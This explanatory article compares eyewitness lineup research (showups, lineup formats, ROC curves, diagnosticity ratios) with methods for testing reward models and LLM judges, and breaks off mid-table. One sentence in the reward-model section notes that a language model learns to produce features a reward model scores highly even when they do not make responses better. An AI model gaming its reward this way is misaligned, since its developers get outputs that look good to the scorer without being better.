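# What eyewitness lineup research suggests about testing reward models

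## Showups, lineups and the tests used for reward models

In an eyewitness identification test, police show a witness one or more people, or photographs of people, to find out whether the witness recognises the culprit. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on these tests since the 1970s, and much of that work compares showing the suspect alone with showing the suspect among other people who look similar. A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's outputs, so that developers can train the language model to produce better outputs or pick the best of several. Developers who test how well a reward model separates good responses from bad ones must also choose a format, which can be one response, a pair or a larger set. The research on witnesses may help with that choice, provided that the reasons behind its results also hold for a machine.

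### How police test a witness

The simplest procedure is the showup. Police stop someone near the scene who fits the description, bring the witness over, and ask whether this is the person. The witness says yes or no. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in a manual on scientific evidence, gives the case for and against showups. The witness's memory is fresh, but a witness who sees a single person may infer that the police already believe that person did it.

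A lineup places the suspect among fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. Most lineups in the United States now consist of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, while British police commonly use nine faces. With fillers present, a witness who just wants to be helpful cannot tell from the set-up whom the police suspect. Fillers also reveal one kind of error, since the police know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, call this a relatively harmless mistake, because nobody will arrest the filler. Picking an innocent suspect is dangerous because it adds to the police's existing suspicion.

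This protection depends on the suspect not standing out. Researchers call a lineup fair if the fillers match the witness's description as well as the suspect does, and biased if they do not. The National Academies' guide illustrates a biased lineup with the case of a Californian, Uriah Courtney. Two witnesses had described an attacker with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous in the set. Both witnesses picked him, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. He served eight years before DNA from the victim's clothing excluded him, and left prison in 2013.

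In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces together. In a sequential lineup, the faces appear one at a time, and the witness decides on each before seeing the next. In one experiment, reported in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, participants in the simultaneous condition had a "yes" button under each face and a single button for "none of these persons", while those in the sequential condition had to answer yes or no six times. Most experiments on sequential lineups end at the first yes. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* explains that the sequential format is meant to stop witnesses from picking whoever looks most like the culprit relative to the others. Scientific American's *Paired Comparisons Could Mean Better Witness Identifications* describes an intermediate format that researchers have also tried, in which the witness makes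 a series of choices between two faces.

However the faces are shown, the witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or say that the culprit is not there, which researchers call rejecting the lineup. Which answer is correct depends on whether the suspect is guilty, which the police don't know. The lineup is target-present if the suspect is guilty and target-absent if the suspect is innocent. In a target-absent lineup, rejection is the only correct answer.

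A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup, which gives six possible outcomes across target-present and target-absent lineups. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, by the psychologists Wixted and Mickes (2018), works through an invented example. In target-present lineups, 70% of witnesses pick the guilty suspect, 20% pick a filler and 10% reject the lineup. In target-absent lineups, 6% pick the innocent suspect, 30% pick a filler and 64% reject the lineup. The hit rate is therefore 0.70. The false identification rate is 0.06, even though 36% of witnesses in target-absent lineups picked an innocent person, because it excludes filler picks, which are wrong but could not have led to a conviction.

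### The mock-crime experiment

Psychologists measure these rates by staging crimes, because in most police cases nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty. Participants watch a theft or an assault, usually on video, and later face a lineup that the researcher has built with or without the culprit. Since the researcher knows who did it, they can score every answer as right or wrong.

In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) showed 1,565 participants a video of about 130 seconds in which four men in Bayern München clothing attack a Borussia Dortmund fan at a bus station. Each participant watched one of two versions, which showed the same events with different actors, each matched to a counterpart in build and hair. Participants were warned that the culprit might be missing from any lineup, and then saw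 four simultaneous lineups of six faces. In two lineups the suspect was an actor from the version they had watched, and in the other two he was an actor from the version they had not. The same photograph therefore served as the guilty suspect for some participants and the innocent suspect for others, so differences between the photographs could not explain differences in the answers.

The main purpose of the experiment was to study confidence, but its counts also show how witnesses fare on the basic task. Pooled over all conditions, they come to these shares:

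| Answer | Culprit present | Culprit absent |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the suspect | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| Picked a filler | 30.6% | 40.3% |
| Rejected the lineup | 29.8% | 46.4% |

Participants had seen the faces clearly, from several angles, minutes before, but they identified the culprit in only two lineups out of five, and when he was absent they picked someone more often than not. The right-hand column also suggests bias, because the innocent suspect drew 13.3% of the answers while the five fillers together drew 40.3%, or about 8% each. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the counts and estimated that, when a witness detected neither the culprit's presence nor his absence, there was a 6% chance that the witness chose the suspect because his photograph stood out. Some unfairness remained even though they had matched the fillers to the suspects in build, hair colour and hairstyle,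 and standardised the lighting and backgrounds.

Some laboratory lineups don't offer all three answers. Pennekamp and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 100 participants who had studied twelve faces and then viewed twelve lineups. Every lineup contained a studied face, and participants were told this and had to choose a face. This forced choice doesn't match police work well, because the culprit may well be missing from a real lineup, but many tests of reward models have the same structure.

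### What a reward model is and how developers train one

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind chat systems such as ChatGPT. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model can score far more responses than human judges could, but if it gives high scores for features that don't make a response better, the language model learns to produce those features.

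A scalar reward model gives each response a single number. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. In the models that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, the new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the end of the response.

The training data contain no scores, only preferences, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

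$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) writes it as $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a half-trained model gives "Canberra" a score of 2.0 and "Sydney" a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer "Canberra" 82% of the time. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator preferred "Canberra", the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, about 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the scores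 had been reversed, the model would have given that choice a probability of 0.18. The loss would have been about 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores four and a half times as hard.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the loss at 0.20. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so it gives no meaning to any single score, including zero. A tester who wants a yes-or-no verdict from a scalar reward model has to set a cut-off some other way, for instance by using responses already known to be correct or incorrect.

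A judge model, by contrast, is a language model that reads the prompt, one or more responses and usually a list of criteria, and then writes a verdict. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses in *JUDGESTEALER*. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single response. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two, sometimes with a tie allowed, and in listwise judging, it ranks a larger set. The same judge can serve many tasks because its criteria are in the prompt, whereas a scalar reward model learns its criteria from training data. However, a judge's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and randomness in text generation.

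Some developers train judges specifically for this work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares scalar reward models with generative ones, which write a critique of the response and then derive a score from it. The team failed to build a generative reward model from an ordinary chat model, and succeeded only with a model that already reasoned before answering.

### One response, two, or many

Tests of reward models and judges differ in how many responses each question contains. When there is only one, the model or judge gives a verdict on it. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of computer-using agents, AI systems that operate a computer to carry out a task. The judge receives the instruction and a record of what the agent did, and answers SUCCESS or FAIL with a short justification.

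The classic format for testing reward models is a pair of responses. Each item in Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench benchmark has a prompt, a response that people have verified as better, and a worse response. The flaw in the worse response may be small but is meant to be checkable, such as a bug in code or a false statement. The reward model scores each response separately, and the item counts as correct if the better response scores higher. Random scores would give 50% accuracy.

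*JudgeBench* (2024) tests both pairwise judges and reward models on pairs of responses, but the same pair can be a rather different task for each. A pairwise judge reads the two responses together and can check one against the other. A reward model scores each response independently, and the tester then compares the scores.

Larger sets of responses resemble best-of-N, in which a system draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model or judge ranks highest. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, combines 16,038 pairs labelled by human preference with 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses checked for correctness. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) is closer to a police lineup. It tests whether judges can find the verified original record of a research agent's work among several alternatives that contain failures.

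### Where the two kinds of test correspond

The parts of an identification test have rough counterparts in a test of a reward model:

| Eyewitness test | Reward-model test |
|---|---|
| Witness | Scalar reward model or judge model |
| Memory of the culprit | Standard learned from preferences or stated in the prompt |
| Suspect | Response under test |
| Filler | Response known to be wrong |
| Showup | Verdict on one response |
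| Simultaneous lineup | Choice among responses that a judge reads together |
| Sequential lineup | Verdict on each response in turn |
| Rejecting the lineup | "None of these is correct", where the test allows it |

No published study appears to apply lineup research to the testing of reward models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory, as many eyewitness researchers do, to separate how well 14 judges tell right from wrong from how readily they accept an answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the same framework to language models in general. Neither draws on lineups. Among lineup studies, *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* uses generative AI to produce faces for police lineups, and *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) concerns faces returned by searches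 of large image galleries. Witnesses discriminate better with lineups than with showups, which Colloff and Wixted, in *Why are lineups better than showups*, attribute to the comparison of faces. Extending this finding to reward models is an inference from that mechanism, because no one appears to have run the experiment on the models themselves.

The correspondence is loosest for scalar reward models. Wixted and Mickes describe the simplest account of how a witness uses a lineup: each face, considered in isolation, produces a memory signal, and the witness identifies the person with the strongest signal if it exceeds a threshold. This is a simplification, since witnesses can and perhaps do compare the faces. A scalar reward model, however, does score each response in isolation, and a test like RewardBench then picks the highest score without applying a threshold. Each response is therefore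 a separate showup for the model, even when the tester has set up a lineup. Only a judge model that reads several responses together does anything like comparing the faces in a lineup.

"Correct" is also less clearly defined than "guilty". Each person in a lineup either committed the crime or did not, and at most one of them is the culprit. Two responses to a prompt can both be right, or one can be better than the other without either being good. Lambert and colleagues report that accuracy on older sets of preference data cannot rise much above 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. The comparison with lineups is most reliable where correctness can be checked, as in mathematics or code, and least reliable where the label reflects a personal preference.

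A benchmark also resembles a mock-crime experiment rather than a real police lineup. Its builders know which responses are wrong, just as Bell and colleagues knew which men had been in the video. Nobody has that knowledge when a reward model is used in training or best-of-N. None of the N responses is known in advance to be wrong, the way a lineup's fillers are known to be innocent, and all of them may be wrong. Witnesses who choose wrongly in a police lineup often pick a filler, which reveals the mistake, whereas a bad choice in best-of-N looks the same as a good one.

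Finally, a witness's memory fades, and the test itself can alter it. Bell and colleagues note that answers and confidence are most reliable on the first test, and that later statements are likely to be contaminated. Eyewitness researchers therefore cannot show someone the same suspect in a showup and then in a lineup and treat the second answer as unaffected by the first. Instead, they compare separate groups, which takes hundreds or thousands of participants. Questioning does not change a reward model with fixed weights. Testers can give it the same responses in every format it accepts, repeat the question as often as a judge's randomness requires, and compare the answers item by item.

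## How to measure whether one format is more diagnostic than another

An experiment that compares two lineup formats produces two rates for each: the hit rate, which is the share of guilty suspects that witnesses identified, and the false identification rate, which is the share of innocent suspects they identified. If one format has a higher hit rate and a lower false identification rate, it is better. Often, however, both rates are lower for one format. Its witnesses may be better at telling the guilty from the innocent, or they may only be more reluctant to pick anyone. For more than 25 years, eyewitness researchers relied on a measure that does not separate these two explanations.

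### The diagnosticity ratio

The diagnosticity ratio is the hit rate divided by the false identification rate. It gave the sequential lineup its reputation as the more diagnostic format. In 1985 the psychologists Lindsay and Wells compared their new sequential format with the simultaneous one. *Evaluating Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, by Wixted and Mickes, reproduces their results. In simultaneous lineups, witnesses identified 58% of guilty suspects and 43% of innocent ones, a ratio of 1.35. In sequential lineups, they identified 50% and 17%, a ratio of 2.94. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, the ratio is also the odds that an identified suspect is guilty, so those odds were nearly three to one for the sequential format and not much better than even for the simultaneous one.

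The trouble is that the ratio also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious. Signal detection theory, the standard account of recognition memory, shows why. The memory signals from innocent faces vary in strength around an average of 0, and those from guilty faces vary around a higher average. In the simplest version, both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The witness says yes when the signal exceeds a response criterion $c$, so in a showup

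$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false identification rate} = \Phi(-c),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Take a witness with a d′ of 1.5 and vary only the criterion:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False identification rate | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 3.4 |
| 1.50 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 7.5 |
| 2.25 | 22.7% | 1.2% | 18.5 |

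The witness's memory is equally good in all three rows, but the ratio rises more than fivefold. This happens because a bell curve falls off proportionally faster the further you go from its centre. Moving the criterion from 1.50 to 2.25 removes just over half of the hits but more than four fifths of the false identifications. Choosing a format by this ratio would therefore favour one in which witnesses almost never pick anyone.

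Real witnesses show the same pattern. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (2012), Mickes, Flowe and Wixted recalculated the ratio from an earlier experiment by Brewer and Wells, which included 600 target-present and 600 target-absent lineups for a thief. For the same witnesses and lineups, the ratio was 9.0 when they counted every identification and 43.2 when they counted only those made with at least 90% confidence.

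Defenders of the ratio reply that it measures what courts want to know, which is how far an identification should raise the odds of guilt. Wixted and Mickes agree that this is the right question about one identified suspect. But a police chief choosing a format faces a different question, because even a poor format can reach a high ratio if the police count only very confident identifications. Wixted, Gronlund and Mickes (2014) add that the ratio researchers usually reported, which included low-confidence picks, is probably the one least relevant to a court.

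### Building an ROC curve

Each format can produce many pairs of rates, so a fair comparison needs more than one pair from each. Researchers can get these pairs without extra experiments by asking witnesses how confident they are. Ignoring the least confident identifications has much the same effect as asking witnesses to be more cautious.

Gronlund, Wixted and Mickes, in *Evaluating Eyewitness Identification Procedures Using ROC Analysis*, work through an example. They start from Lindsay and Wells's totals for sequential lineups and imagine 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, which gives 50 hits and 17 false identifications. The original confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are not available in enough detail, so they invent a plausible set. The first step is to count only the identifications with a confidence of 7. The next is to add those with a confidence of 6, and so on down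 the scale:

| Confidence counted | Hits per 100 | False identifications per 100 | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 6 | 1 | 6.00 | 0.77 |
| 6 or more | 21 | 4 | 5.25 | 0.94 |
| 5 or more | 24 | 5 | 4.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 or more | 37 | 9 | 4.11 | 1.01 |
| 3 or more | 43 | 12 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 or more | 46 | 14 | 3.29 | 0.98 |
| All | 50 | 17 | 2.94 | 0.95 |

Each row gives one point on a graph, with the false identification rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. The line through the points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Witnesses who could not tell guilty from innocent suspects would produce points on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The better witnesses can tell the two apart, the further the curve bows above the diagonal.

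A format whose curve lies above another's is better whatever balance of errors the police prefer, because it gives them more hits at any false identification rate they are willing to accept. They can reach that rate by telling witnesses to be more careful or by disregarding hesitant identifications.

Researchers usually summarize a curve's height by the area under it. For a showup, the curve runs all the way to the top right corner, and the area ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. The curve for a fair six-person lineup can't extend past a false identification rate of about 0.167, because even if every witness picked someone from a target-absent lineup, only one in six would pick the innocent suspect. Researchers therefore use the partial area, or pAUC, up to some maximum false identification rate. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a pAUC of about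 0.054 up to a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.014 for guessing.

A pAUC means little without another to compare it with, and both must cover the same range of false identification rates. The range usually ends at the highest rate that the more cautious format reached. This avoids guessing how that format's curve would have continued, but it leaves out part of the other curve. Wixted and Mickes acknowledge that the curves could cross beyond this limit, in which case the better format would depend on how many false identifications the police could tolerate.

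### When pAUC and d′ disagree

Many older experiments reported only one pair of rates for each format. One pair is still enough to estimate d′ as $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false identification rate})$, where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The formula comes from a theory about single items, not lineups, but it works fairly well in practice. In *Missing the information needed to perform ROC analysis?*, Mickes, Moreland and colleagues compared both measures with pAUC across 12 experimental conditions and found a correlation of 0.92 for d′ and 0.71 for the diagnosticity ratio.

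The two measures can still disagree, because d′ in the strict sense describes the signals in a witness's memory, while pAUC describes how well the witness's answers sort suspects. Those answers also depend on the witness's criterion, which may vary between decisions. Wixted and Mickes simulated simultaneous lineups with a d′ of 1.4 and sequential lineups with a d′ of 1.6, but let the criterion in the sequential lineups vary from one decision to the next with a standard deviation of 0.75. The sequential lineups produced the lower ROC curve despite their higher d′.

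The arithmetic is easiest to see with a single face. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 0.75, its variance adds to that of the signal, and the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$. Dividing a d′ of 1.6 by 1.25 gives 1.28, which is less than 1.4. A psychologist who wants to know how a format affects memory should estimate the underlying d′, but the police need the curve because they have to act on witnesses' answers.

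A whole curve is also preferable when signals from guilty faces vary more than signals from innocent ones, because the simple d′ formula then gives different values at different criteria, even when the witness's memory hasn't changed. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, report that recognition memory experiments consistently find this unequal variation, and that researchers who overlooked it have drawn wrong conclusions.

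### How the evidence on sequential lineups changed

By 2011 the case for sequential lineups looked strong. In a meta-analysis, Steblay, Dysart and Wells found average hit rates of 52% for simultaneous and 44% for sequential lineups, and false identification rates of 28% and 15%. The ratio of hits to false identifications was therefore 1.86 for simultaneous lineups and 2.93 for sequential ones. Police had already begun to act on such results. The International Association of Chiefs of Police encouraged the sequential format from 2006, and in a 2013 survey about 30% of US law enforcement agencies had adopted it, either in place of the simultaneous format or alongside it.

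Not every experiment had the same result. Gronlund and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment with 2,529 participants that compared the two formats under 24 sets of conditions. The ratio was significantly higher for sequential lineups in two comparisons and for simultaneous lineups in three.

Even a consistent difference in the ratio would not have shown which format was more diagnostic. With only one point for each format, the sequential curve could be higher, the simultaneous curve could be higher, or both points could lie on the same curve, with sequential witnesses merely being more cautious. The older data did not refute the sequential advantage either. The d′ calculated from the averages in the meta-analysis is 0.89 for sequential lineups and 0.63 for simultaneous ones, but two other reviews that used d′, by Clark and by Palmer and Brewer, found the formats about equal.

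Mickes, Flowe and Wixted were the first to compare simultaneous and sequential lineups using ROC curves from confidence ratings. Participants watched a video of a young man stealing a laptop from an empty office, then solved anagrams to clear his face from their working memory. Each participant saw one lineup, simultaneous or sequential, with or without the thief. In the sequential condition, they saw every face, but only their first yes counted. Both runs of the first experiment used fair lineups. In the second experiment, when the thief was absent from the lineup, the innocent suspect was a digitally altered photograph of him.

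| Experiment | Participants | Simultaneous: hits, false identifications | Sequential: hits, false identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, six faces | 598 students in a laboratory | 64.0%, 5.7% | 33.3%, 4.9% |
| 1b, six faces | 631 people online | 53.0%, 9.8% | 38.5%, 8.2% |
| 2, eight faces, with a lookalike | 556 people online | 49.6%, 26.2% | 41.7%, 22.3% |

The simultaneous curve was higher in all three, but the difference was statistically significant only in the laboratory. The pAUC there was 0.13 for simultaneous lineups and 0.09 for sequential ones, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 in experiment 1b. (These areas are too large for the false identification rates in the table. They fit if the horizontal axis counted all picks from target-absent lineups instead of a sixth of them, which would not change the comparison.) The results are therefore stronger evidence against a sequential advantage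 than for a simultaneous one.

Mickes and colleagues used experiment 1b to show how the ratio could have misled them. If witnesses had picked someone from a simultaneous lineup at any level of confidence, but from a sequential lineup only when they were at least 60% confident, the sequential format would have had the higher ratio, 6.4 against 5.4. But if only simultaneous identifications made with at least 70% confidence are counted, the simultaneous lineup has almost the same false identification rate as the sequential lineup (5.7% against 5.6%) and a higher hit rate (43.2% against 35.9%).

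The change of measure does not explain the whole reversal. Without any adjustment for confidence, the ratio was 11.2 for simultaneous and 6.8 for sequential lineups in experiment 1a, 5.4 and 4.7 in experiment 1b, and 1.9 for both formats in experiment 2. Even the old measure showed no sequential advantage in these experiments, so they differed from the older ones in their results as well as in their analysis. Mickes, Moreland and colleagues mention as one possible reason that a laboratory that had found unusually large sequential advantages did not report balancing whether the suspect appeared early or late in the sequence.

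Other laboratories then ran their own ROC comparisons. Wixted and Mickes reviewed them in 2018 and reported that every study had found the pAUC for the simultaneous format to be equal to or higher than that for the sequential format. In 2014 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called ROC analysis "a positive and promising step" and preferred it to the ratio. The chiefs of police dropped their recommendation of the sequential format in 2016 and declared both formats valid. In January 2017 the Department of Justice told federal investigators that they could use either.

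### Objections to the curve

The ROC curve has critics, and several of their objections matter more for reward models than they do for police work.

Wells, Smalarz and Smith object that a lineup has three outcomes but an ROC curve represents only two. The curve counts both filler picks and rejections as cases where the witness did not identify the suspect, although only a rejection can be correct. They imagine two lineups in which witnesses identify 68% of guilty and 10% of innocent suspects. Hardly any witnesses pick a filler in the first lineup, but many do in the second. Both lineups fall at the same point on the graph, although witnesses make far more mistakes in the second.

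In *ROC Analysis Measures Objective Discriminability for any Eyewitness Identification Procedure*, Wixted and Mickes reply that witnesses are supposed to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, which they do about equally well in both imagined lineups. The lineups differ in how well witnesses tell guilty suspects from fillers, but that difference has no legal consequences. The diagnosticity ratio leaves out filler picks too, so the objection gives no reason to go back to it. When Wixted and Mickes replotted the 2012 data with every pick counted, the simultaneous format still performed better.

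In a follow-up, *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, the critics put more weight on the information in filler picks and rejections. Both are evidence that the suspect is innocent, and a curve that merges them hides how strong each is. Wixted and Mickes accept that these responses are slightly informative but regard suspect identifications as far more consequential. How much this matters depends on how investigators act on the responses. If a filler pick leads them to drop a suspect, a format that produces informative filler picks has value that the ordinary curve doesn't measure.

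To measure usefulness directly, Smith and colleagues propose an alternative to pAUC called deviation from perfect performance, which compares each procedure with an ideal one that identifies every guilty suspect and no innocent ones. In its simplest form, it adds the share of guilty suspects missed to the share of innocent suspects identified, so lower scores are better. It can also give more weight to whichever error is more serious. With equal weights, Lindsay and Wells's results favor sequential lineups, which score 0.67 against 0.85 for simultaneous lineups. Experiment 1a favors simultaneous lineups, which score 0.42 against 0.72 for sequential. An advantage over pAUC is that researchers don't have to cut off part of a curve to make the curves the same length.

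But this measure also changes with the criterion. For the witness with a d′ of 1.5, it is 0.45, 0.57 or 0.79 at the three criteria in the first table. That makes sense if the format fixes the criterion. Mickes and colleagues had argued in 2012 that the criterion can be changed, and therefore recommended first finding the format with the higher curve, then choosing a point on it. The best point depends on how many suspects are guilty and how harmful each kind of error is. They leave the judgment about harm to policymakers, because no experiment can determine how many missed culprits are as bad as one wrongful conviction.

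Lampinen's objection came from a simulation in which witnesses had the same d′ in showups and six-person lineups, but the showup curve was higher. He argued that if equal memories can produce unequal curves, the area is not a valid way to compare formats. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulation with 10,000 trials of each kind and a much wider range of criteria. At false identification rates below about 0.10, the curves were visually indistinguishable, and pAUC typically differed only in the fourth decimal place. Lampinen had used only fairly lax criteria, which left out the part of the curve where confident identifications lie. *ROC Analysis in Theory and Practice*, another reply to Lampinen, rejects his premise because pAUC was recommended as a measure of how well witnesses distinguish guilty from innocent suspects, not of the quality of their memory signals.

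Rotello and Chen's simulations also suggest that some of the sequential lineup's disadvantage may come from its stopping rule. They kept d′ at 1.5 in both formats and ended the sequential lineup at the first yes. The sequential curve rose and then bent downwards, because a lax witness often says yes to a filler before the culprit appears. When the simulated witness could continue and switch to a stronger match, the curve looked just like the simultaneous one. The 2012 data give this mixed support. When Mickes and colleagues counted later, more confident identifications of the culprit, the gap between formats largely disappeared in experiment 1b but hardly changed in 1a.

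A more recent approach keeps all the outcomes separate. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, describe a witness with four probabilities. The witness detects the culprit's presence with probability $d_P$, or his absence with probability $d_A$. A witness who detects neither may choose the suspect because he stands out, with probability $b$. Otherwise the witness guesses among the $n$ faces with probability $g$, or rejects the lineup. For a target-present lineup this gives

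$$P(\text{suspect}) = d_P + (1-d_P)\left[b + (1-b)\frac{g}{n}\right],$$

$$P(\text{filler}) = (1-d_P)(1-b)\,g\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The remaining answers are rejections. In a target-absent lineup, $d_A$ replaces $d_P$ and detection leads to a rejection instead of an identification.

Solving the equations for the pooled results of the football-fan experiment by Bell, Menne and Buchner gives a $d_P$ of about 0.30, a $d_A$ of 0.07 and a $g$ of 0.55, while $b$ is the 6% chance already mentioned. By the model's estimate, witnesses detected the culprit's absence in only about 7% of target-absent lineups. They picked him in 39.6% of target-present lineups but recognised him in only about 30%, and the other picks were guesses or happened because his photograph stood out. An ROC curve does not separate these three causes.

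The model has as many free parameters as there are independent results to explain, so a good fit is only weak evidence that it is true. Menne and colleagues instead tested it by reanalysing eight published data sets in which the experimenters had changed one thing, such as the viewing conditions or the fairness of the lineup. In each case the corresponding parameter changed. The model assumes that detection is all or nothing, whereas signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees. It also yields four numbers rather than the single ranking a police chief wants, so it is better suited to explaining why two formats differ than to choosing between them.

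### What pairwise accuracy measures in a reward model

Tests of reward models usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct response gets the higher score. If all scores share one scale, this number is also the area under an ROC curve. Each point on the curve represents a pass mark, above which every response is accepted. The point plots the hit rate, which is the share of correct responses accepted, against the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong responses accepted. Lowering the pass mark traces the curve from the bottom left to the top right.

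Suppose a model scores three correct responses at 3, 2 and 1, and three wrong ones at 2.5, 0 and −1. There are nine ways to pair a correct response with a wrong one, and the correct response wins seven of them. Now lower the pass mark from the top. Each time it passes a correct response, the curve steps up by a third, and each time it passes a wrong one, the curve steps right by a third. When it reaches the wrong response at 2.5, it has passed one correct response, so the strip under that step has a height of 1/3. When it reaches the other two wrong responses, it has passed all three correct ones, so those strips have a height of 1. The total area is

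$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{7}{9}.$$

This works for any set of scores. Each strip stands for one wrong response, and its height is the share of correct responses that score higher. The strips' total area is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This can differ from a benchmark's result if some prompts get higher scores than others, because a benchmark compares responses to the same prompt while the curve pools all prompts.

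Pairwise accuracy therefore measures discrimination and does not depend on the response criterion, which makes it a much better measure than the diagnosticity ratio in this respect. But it does not show where to set a pass mark. In the example, pairwise accuracy is 7/9 wherever the pass mark is set. A pass mark of 0.5 accepts every correct response and one in three wrong ones, while a pass mark of 2.75 accepts one in three correct responses and no wrong ones.

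Two models with the same pairwise accuracy can also differ in how many correct responses they accept at a strict pass mark. Suppose wrong responses' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both models. Correct responses' scores have a mean of 1 and the same spread under model A, and a mean of 1.58 and twice the spread under model B. Both models have a pairwise accuracy of 76%. If the pass mark lets through only 1% of wrong responses, model A accepts 9% of correct responses and model B accepts 35%. A developer who wants to filter out nearly all bad responses should therefore compare partial areas under the ROC curve at low false acceptance rates, much as eyewitness researchers do.

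Accuracy figures from different formats are not comparable either. If half the responses are correct and d′ is 1.5 with equal spreads, the best possible criterion gives the right verdict on 77% of single responses. In pairs, the same scores give an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or 86%. The model scored each response separately, so it gained nothing from seeing two. Pairs are easier because the difference between two scores carries more information than one score. Wixted and Mickes make the same point about human recognition tests, where people do better choosing between two items than giving yes-or-no answers, even if their memory is unchanged. A tester who finds that a judge model does better on pairs should therefore check whether the improvement is larger than the formula predicts before crediting the side-by-side view.

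Tests of reward models should not follow the eyewitness convention of leaving filler picks out of the false identification rate. Best-of-N has no harmless fillers, because the system uses whichever response it picks. Wells, Smalarz and Smith's objection to this convention is debatable for lineups but seems decisive here. This is an inference from what happens after a wrong pick in each setting, not a finding about reward models.

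A curve used in radiology fits this case better. Wixted and Mickes describe a task in which radiologists look at an X-ray divided into four quadrants and mark the one with a tumour, if there is one. The vertical axis shows how often they mark the right quadrant when there is a tumour. The horizontal axis shows how often they mark any quadrant when there is none. For a reward model, the vertical axis would be the share of sets containing a correct response from which the model picks a correct one, and the horizontal axis would be the share of sets with no correct response from which it picks any response. Varying the pass mark for the top score would trace the curve. A benchmark that forces the model to choose measures only the far right end, where the pass mark is so low that the model always picks something.

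## Why witnesses do better with lineups than with showups

ROC curves removed the case for sequential lineups but strengthened the case against showups. Colloff and Wixted wrote in 2019 that nobody disputed that simultaneous lineups produce a higher curve than showups, and that the disagreement was only about why. Witnesses might benefit from comparing the faces, or they might make some of their mistaken identifications by picking fillers instead of the suspect. Some witnesses also say yes much more readily than others, which might reduce accuracy more in showups than in lineups. The reason matters for reward models because a scalar reward model does not compare responses and best-of-N has no known fillers.

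### How large the advantage is

*Effect of Retention Interval on Showup and Lineup Performance*, by Wetmore, Neuschatz and colleagues, reports that most older studies found showups less diagnostic of guilt than lineups, but several found the opposite. A 2009 review by Clark and Godfrey suggested a reason to prefer showups when police can hold them quickly. The estimated risk that an identified person was innocent was 20% for immediate showups and 30% for lineups held the next day, so a fresher memory might make up for the worse format.

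To test this, Wetmore and colleagues showed 1,486 participants a video in which a man jumps out from behind bushes and steals a woman's purse. His face is visible for about 15 seconds. Either about five minutes or 48 hours later, each participant took an identification test with either one photograph or a simultaneous lineup of six.

| Time of test | Lineup pAUC | Showup pAUC |
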